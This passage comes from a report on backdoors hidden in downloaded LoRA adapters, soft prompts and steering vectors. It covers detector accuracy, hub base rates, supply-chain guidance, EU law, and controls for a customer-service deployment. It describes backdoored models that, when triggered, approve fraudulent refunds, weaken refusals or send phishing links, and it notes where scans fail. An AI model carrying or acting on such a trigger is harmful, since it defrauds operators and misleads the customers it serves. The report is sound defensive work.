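|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| All ten are 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.47 |
| One is 5, the others are 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 7.60 |

Before using the adapter, the operator runs 40 clean prompts through it and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the spike score at each place. LoRAScan keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least, since an unusual value is easier to see against a steady background. For a new prompt, it averages the standardised scores over those places:

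S = average of (s − μ)/σ

It rejects the prompt before the model answers if S exceeds

τ = median + 4.45 × MAD

Both figures come from the values of S for the 40 clean prompts. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those values from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it changes little if one or two prompts are unusual.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters, covering five models, five types of attack and three harmful behaviours. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger. It wrongly rejected 3.41% of 12,475 clean prompts, and 7.3% in the worst combination of model and behaviour. The detection rate fell to 81% when LoRAScan monitored every place instead of the steadiest 5%, and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%.

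The false-positive rate was higher than intended. The threshold would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts if their scores followed a normal distribution, but the actual rate was more than 30 times that. Forty prompts is a small sample for estimating how often rare high scores occur. All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the tests don't give the false-positive rate for an adapter without one, which is what most operators will be running.

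LoRAScan takes about 12 seconds to set up for each adapter, then about 30 milliseconds to check each prompt. At these error rates, a service that receives a million requests a day, ten of them containing the trigger, would reject about 34,000 ordinary requests daily and let through about one triggered request a week. Some services could accept that, but others would lose too many customers. LoRAScan also needs access to the adapter's internal values, so it can't monitor an adapter already merged into the base model.

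### Why perfect scores may not carry over

In all three studies of static scans, the researchers trained both the clean and the backdoored adapters themselves, so their detectors had to separate two groups that differed in little except the poisoning. Adapters on a public hub come from thousands of people who choose different data, ranks, training lengths and matrices to modify, and all of these choices affect the weights. Such differences had already caused an error in Dong and colleagues' scan, which grouped adapters by training settings instead of by backdoor.

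Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used different random selections of data for training and testing, but their test adapters came from the same datasets as their training adapters, used the same two kinds of trigger and had the same rank. They assumed that the attacker did not try to avoid detection. The adapters also appear to have modified only one layer, whereas most shared adapters modify many. In a separate experiment, clean and backdoored adapters were far easier to tell apart at layer 21 than at layer 9, so a detector that reads a single layer may depend heavily on the attacker having used that layer.

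The studies' findings also conflict on what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored updates were more concentrated in a few directions. Lelle found that measures of concentration did little better than chance and considered the idea decisively rejected. That conclusion is too strong, because one of Lelle's own entropy measures had an AUC of 0.92 on the smaller Qwen model. The two studies used different tasks, models and sets of matrices, so each pattern may be real for the adapters in which it appeared. A defender with an unfamiliar adapter has no good way to know which pattern to expect.

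Small test sets add uncertainty. Zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is encouraging, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would achieve that one time in 20. Lelle's thresholds are based on only four clean adapters.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues list as an open problem the development of defences that work across different configurations. Even a detector that did so would miss a backdoor that exists only after two harmless-looking adapters are merged, unless it scanned the combination.

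### Ten bad adapters among 100,000

A hub that scans everything also has to deal with the rarity of malicious files. Suppose it hosts 100,000 adapters, ten of them malicious, and its scanner detects 90% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of the about 1,009 flagged adapters (0.9%) are malicious. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and malicious adapters, 99% of the adapters the same scanner flagged would be malicious. The percentages differ, even though the scanner's error rates are the same, because the hub has 9,999 clean adapters for every malicious one.

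The scan has some value. A flagged adapter is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, and an adapter that passes is about a tenth as likely as a random one. But to find nine malicious adapters, somebody also has to investigate a thousand from honest authors, and there is no quick way to prove that a flagged adapter is clean.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 clean adapters, for half the alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 33,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Sun and colleagues' whole collection has only 13,300 adapters, including the backdoored ones.

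A follow-up test on the flagged adapters would help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 8 malicious and 10 clean adapters would remain flagged. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Across Lelle's 34 adapters, the weight score and the behavioural gap had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the two tests share some information.

Nobody knows how many adapters on public hubs have backdoors trained into them. The five malicious models Düzgün reported among 3.27 million repositories involved altered templates and attached malware, so they can't be used to estimate this number. If backdoored adapters are rarer than ten in 100,000, an even smaller share of alarms will be correct.

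False alarms matter less to an operator choosing a single adapter than to a hub. The operator loses the use of one adapter and may find a similar one from someone else, so they can reject anything suspicious without proving that it is malicious. A hub that removed a thousand honest authors' work on the same evidence would soon face complaints.

### Scanning soft prompts, caches and steering vectors

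PEFTGuard, the 20-statistic detector and LoRAScan all work on the matrices of LoRA-type adapters, so they don't apply directly to the other kinds of artifact. Behavioural testing transfers more easily because it needs only the model's answers. A tester could run the same questions with and without a soft prompt, prefix, trained cache or steering vector, but would need new thresholds and still wouldn't know the trigger.

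A defender can statically scan a steering vector for one known effect, a change in refusals, by measuring its projection on the refusal direction. A vector that promotes a brand or inserts false information could pass this scan.

The closest equivalent to PEFTGuard for soft prompts is Huang and colleagues' detector for image models. LMSanitator searches only the base model, so it cannot find a backdoor in a soft prompt. Translating the soft prompt into its nearest words cannot find one either. Li and colleagues also list some attacks on a model's embeddings, the vectors that a soft prompt adds to, as unsolved.

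A recipient of a trained cache who has the source documents can check the model's answers against them. A classifier like PEFTGuard would need many clean and backdoored caches for each base model, but people have published very few caches of any kind so far.

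## What should an operator do before and after loading one?

No scan can reliably find a backdoor in one of these files, so an operator should treat the file as untrusted, test it in the setup where it will run, and limit the damage it could do. Official guidance recommends most of these steps, but it is written mostly for whole models, and a company could follow much of it and still leave a downloaded adapter out of its inventory.

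### Which files the guidance names

OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, lists the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, mentions LoRA adapters and warns that servers such as vLLM can download them and apply them to a running model. In one of its attack scenarios, a supplier provides a harmful adapter that somebody merges into a model on Hugging Face. In another, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter, which then runs malicious code inside the victim's model. The second scenario confuses malicious code with trained behaviour, which an adapter can carry without containing any code.

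OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. Supply-chain risk fell from third place to fourth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking combines a practitioner vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Those databases mostly record flaws that somebody has noticed, so the lower rank is weak evidence about the risk from trained backdoors.

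MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* lists hardware, data, software and the model itself as targets. *Model* describes a victim who downloads a compromised base model and fine-tunes it on private data. Someone who downloads an adapter usually has the reverse problem, because the base model is trustworthy but a stranger did the fine-tuning. *AI Artifacts* covers malware embedded in models or data. The entry that fits adapters best is *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, in which an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update.

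The US standards agency, NIST (2025), covers third-party models, data and plugins in the supply-chain section of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It warns that backdoors can survive a user's fine-tuning and extra safety training, and that ordinary file scanning is not enough to find them. It also advises designing applications to treat the model as untrusted.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued joint guidance with the NSA, the UK's NCSC and five other agencies, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies ask organisations to keep an AI bill of materials and a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. They also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to reduce some poisoning attacks. That advice is doubtful for adapters, since the backdoors Dong and colleagues built still worked after long training on clean data.

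ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, is more specific. It requires operators to keep an inventory that shows how their assets depend on each other, control versions, re-run evaluations on released models and log what the system does. An operator who picks a poorly documented component must assess the risk, justify the choice in writing and share that justification with users.

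In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA and the NCSC, published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The list adds to the general software list, which CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It separates components that a product includes from those it derives from. An adapter in its own file fits the first relationship, and a merged model fits the second. The working group says a bill of materials isn't enough by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

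| Guidance | What it names | Wording that might cover other artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Models, data, LoRA adapters | "PEFT", a family that includes soft prompts and prefixes |
| MITRE, supply-chain entries | Models, data, software, hardware | "AI artifacts" |
| NIST, supply-chain section | Models, data, plugins | "additional artifacts" |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Models, data, software, hardware, services | "components" |
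| ETSI | Models, data, prompts | "components", "other model configuration" |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Models, data, software, hardware | "other model related artifacts" |

None of these texts names soft prompts, prefixes, trained KV caches or steering vectors. ETSI defines a prompt as an input "often in the form of text", which could cover a soft prompt, though ETSI probably didn't have one in mind.

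### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider of an AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. ETSI notes that an operator that changes the system can be both. A company that builds a chatbot from a base model and a downloaded adapter, and runs it under its own name, is therefore probably the chatbot's provider.

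For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk.

Most high-risk duties were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under its proposal, they would start no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies with high-risk systems should check the amended Act rather than the 2024 text. The G7 list is voluntary but may help them comply, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum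 Elements* (2026).

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training an adapter takes far less. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Training an adapter for that model on 10 million tokens takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

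The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, even if they charge nothing for it. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Manufacturers must take due care over third-party components, including open-source ones, and produce a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's duties.

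The Act defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether an adapter containing only numbers counts as a component. This probably makes little practical difference, because the manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole product. The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that a company runs on its own website, but it may cover one that supports an app the company supplies to customers. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

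Both laws make exceptions for open-source work. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to a volunteer who shares software without a commercial purpose, and it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects. The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or have transparency duties, as chatbots do. These exemptions protect the person who shares an adapter, but a company that builds it into a commercial product still has the duties of a provider or manufacturer.

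### A customer-service model

Suppose a phone company runs an 8-billion-parameter open model as a customer-service assistant. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and can look up a customer's account and issue refunds of up to €50. An employee finds an adapter on a model hub. Its author, a stranger to the company, says it makes answers shorter and more accurate.

The company may not need the stranger's file, because it can train its own adapter on past conversations. The attacker in *The Philosopher's Stone* needed only one consumer graphics card, so the hardware shouldn't be an obstacle. The company would spend more on staff time to select conversations, remove personal details and check the result. Training in-house removes the risk that the adapter's author planted a backdoor, but poisoned public data could still introduce one. The adapter might also memorise personal details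 that the staff missed.

ETSI's rule on poorly documented components is another reason to train in-house. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as an example of an acceptable reason to use such a component, and a company that could make the adapter itself would struggle to argue that. A stranger's adapter might be reasonable for writing drafts that employees read before sending. For a public assistant that can issue refunds, training in-house is probably worth the extra work. The remaining controls apply either way, but they matter more if the company downloads the adapter.

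### Recording and fixing what runs

The company should keep an inventory of the base model, tokenizer, chat template, adapter and any other artifact it runs. For each file, the inventory should list the hash, the source, the servers that use it and the person who approved it. It should also record the adapter's strength. If a researcher later reports that the adapter is harmful, the company can use the inventory to find every affected server in minutes.

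Creating the inventory takes a few hours, and keeping it current takes discipline or software that updates it at every release. OWASP overstates when it says a signed inventory prevents tampering. The inventory gives the company a record to compare the files with, but someone has to make the comparison, and even a poisoned adapter can have an accurate entry.

Pinning an exact version protects against someone later replacing the files with harmful ones, but not if the chosen version was already harmful. The company should record the full commit identifier, because a branch name or tag can later point to different files, and keep its own copy in case the author deletes the original. Each server can then check the adapter's hash before loading it. Corrections no longer arrive automatically, so somebody has to review each new version and decide whether to adopt it.

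The company also needs to stop people from replacing the file after approval. It should turn off loading by web request, block the servers from downloading anything from public hubs, and let only its release system write to the adapter folder. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes a single stolen password less useful. These restrictions slow urgent fixes, and a restart may interrupt service. They can't stop someone who controls the release system, or two employees who approve a bad file in good faith.

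### Testing the exact combination

The operator should test the system customers will use, including the compressed base model, the adapter and its strength, the chat template, the system prompt and the serving software. It should ask the same questions with and without the adapter to separate the adapter's effects from faults the base model already had. These tests catch adapters that don't suit the base model or that weaken its refusals, as well as some backdoors.

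A customer-service team's test should include harmful requests, even if few customers make them, because steering vectors made in good faith have weakened refusals. The team should try these requests both plainly and with simple jailbreaks, since the effect was much larger with jailbreaks. The test should also cover harms specific to the business, such as revealing another customer's address or refunding an order that doesn't exist. The company should write some of the requests itself instead of relying entirely on a published set, because one of OWASP's scenarios involves a model tuned to score well on safety benchmarks while hiding narrow triggers.

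The test has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the model complies with 2% of harmful requests without the adapter and 7% with it:

| Harmful requests per version | Observed increase | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −1 to 11 points |
| 300 | 5 points | 2 to 8 points |

With 100 requests, the increase could be chance. With 300, it probably isn't, but someone then has to judge 600 answers, which takes 15 hours at a minute and a half each. Another model could sort the answers first, with a person checking the doubtful cases.

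The company has to repeat the test when it changes any part of the combination. ETSI requires operators to reconsider security risks whenever they add or update a setting, and an adapter's strength is one. Even a thorough test will probably miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

### Limiting what the model can do

A rare trigger doesn't protect a service that is open to the public, because whoever planted the backdoor can pose as a customer and type the trigger as often as they like. If the trigger makes the assistant approve a €50 refund, 1,000 conversations would cost the company €50,000.

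The protection should therefore be in ordinary software outside the model. Before paying a refund, the software can check that the order exists, belongs to the logged-in customer and hasn't already been refunded. It can also send requests to an employee once automatic refunds reach €2,000 in a day, which caps the daily loss at that amount. It should show the model only the current customer's account.

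This follows NIST's advice to treat the model as untrusted, and ETSI similarly requires operators to grant a system only the permissions it needs. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list also advises building systems so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Following this advice takes some programming and makes a few honest customers wait longer. The assistant could still give false advice or send a phishing link. A filter that allows only links to the company's own site would block the phishing link but not the false advice.

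### Logging and removal

The log should record which combination of files produced each answer, not just the adapter's name. The company can list the files' hashes and the settings in one file, then store that file's hash with each conversation. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 20,000 conversations a day add 0.64 MB. Storing the conversations themselves takes more space and creates privacy obligations.

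If a customer reports a suspicious link, the company can use its logs to find everyone else who received answers from the same combination. Logs don't prevent harm, and an attacker who controls the server could falsify them. Sending them immediately to a separate system protects the entries made before the attacker took control.

The company also needs a quick way to remove the adapter. It should keep the previous combination ready to run, with test results showing that it works. A separate adapter is easy to stop using, but if the company merged it into the model, the servers need a complete copy of the old model. After removing the adapter, the company should discard any KV caches computed with it, because the stored keys and values still reflect it. It should also restart open conversations, since answers generated with the adapter remain in the text that the model reads.

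Keeping this fallback takes disk space and an occasional rehearsal, and customers may get worse answers for a while after a switch. Removing the adapter can't reverse refunds or correct advice customers have already followed. The company should let the employee on duty remove it on suspicion alone, because proving that it contains a backdoor could take weeks, while a false alarm would mean only a few days of longer and less accurate answers.
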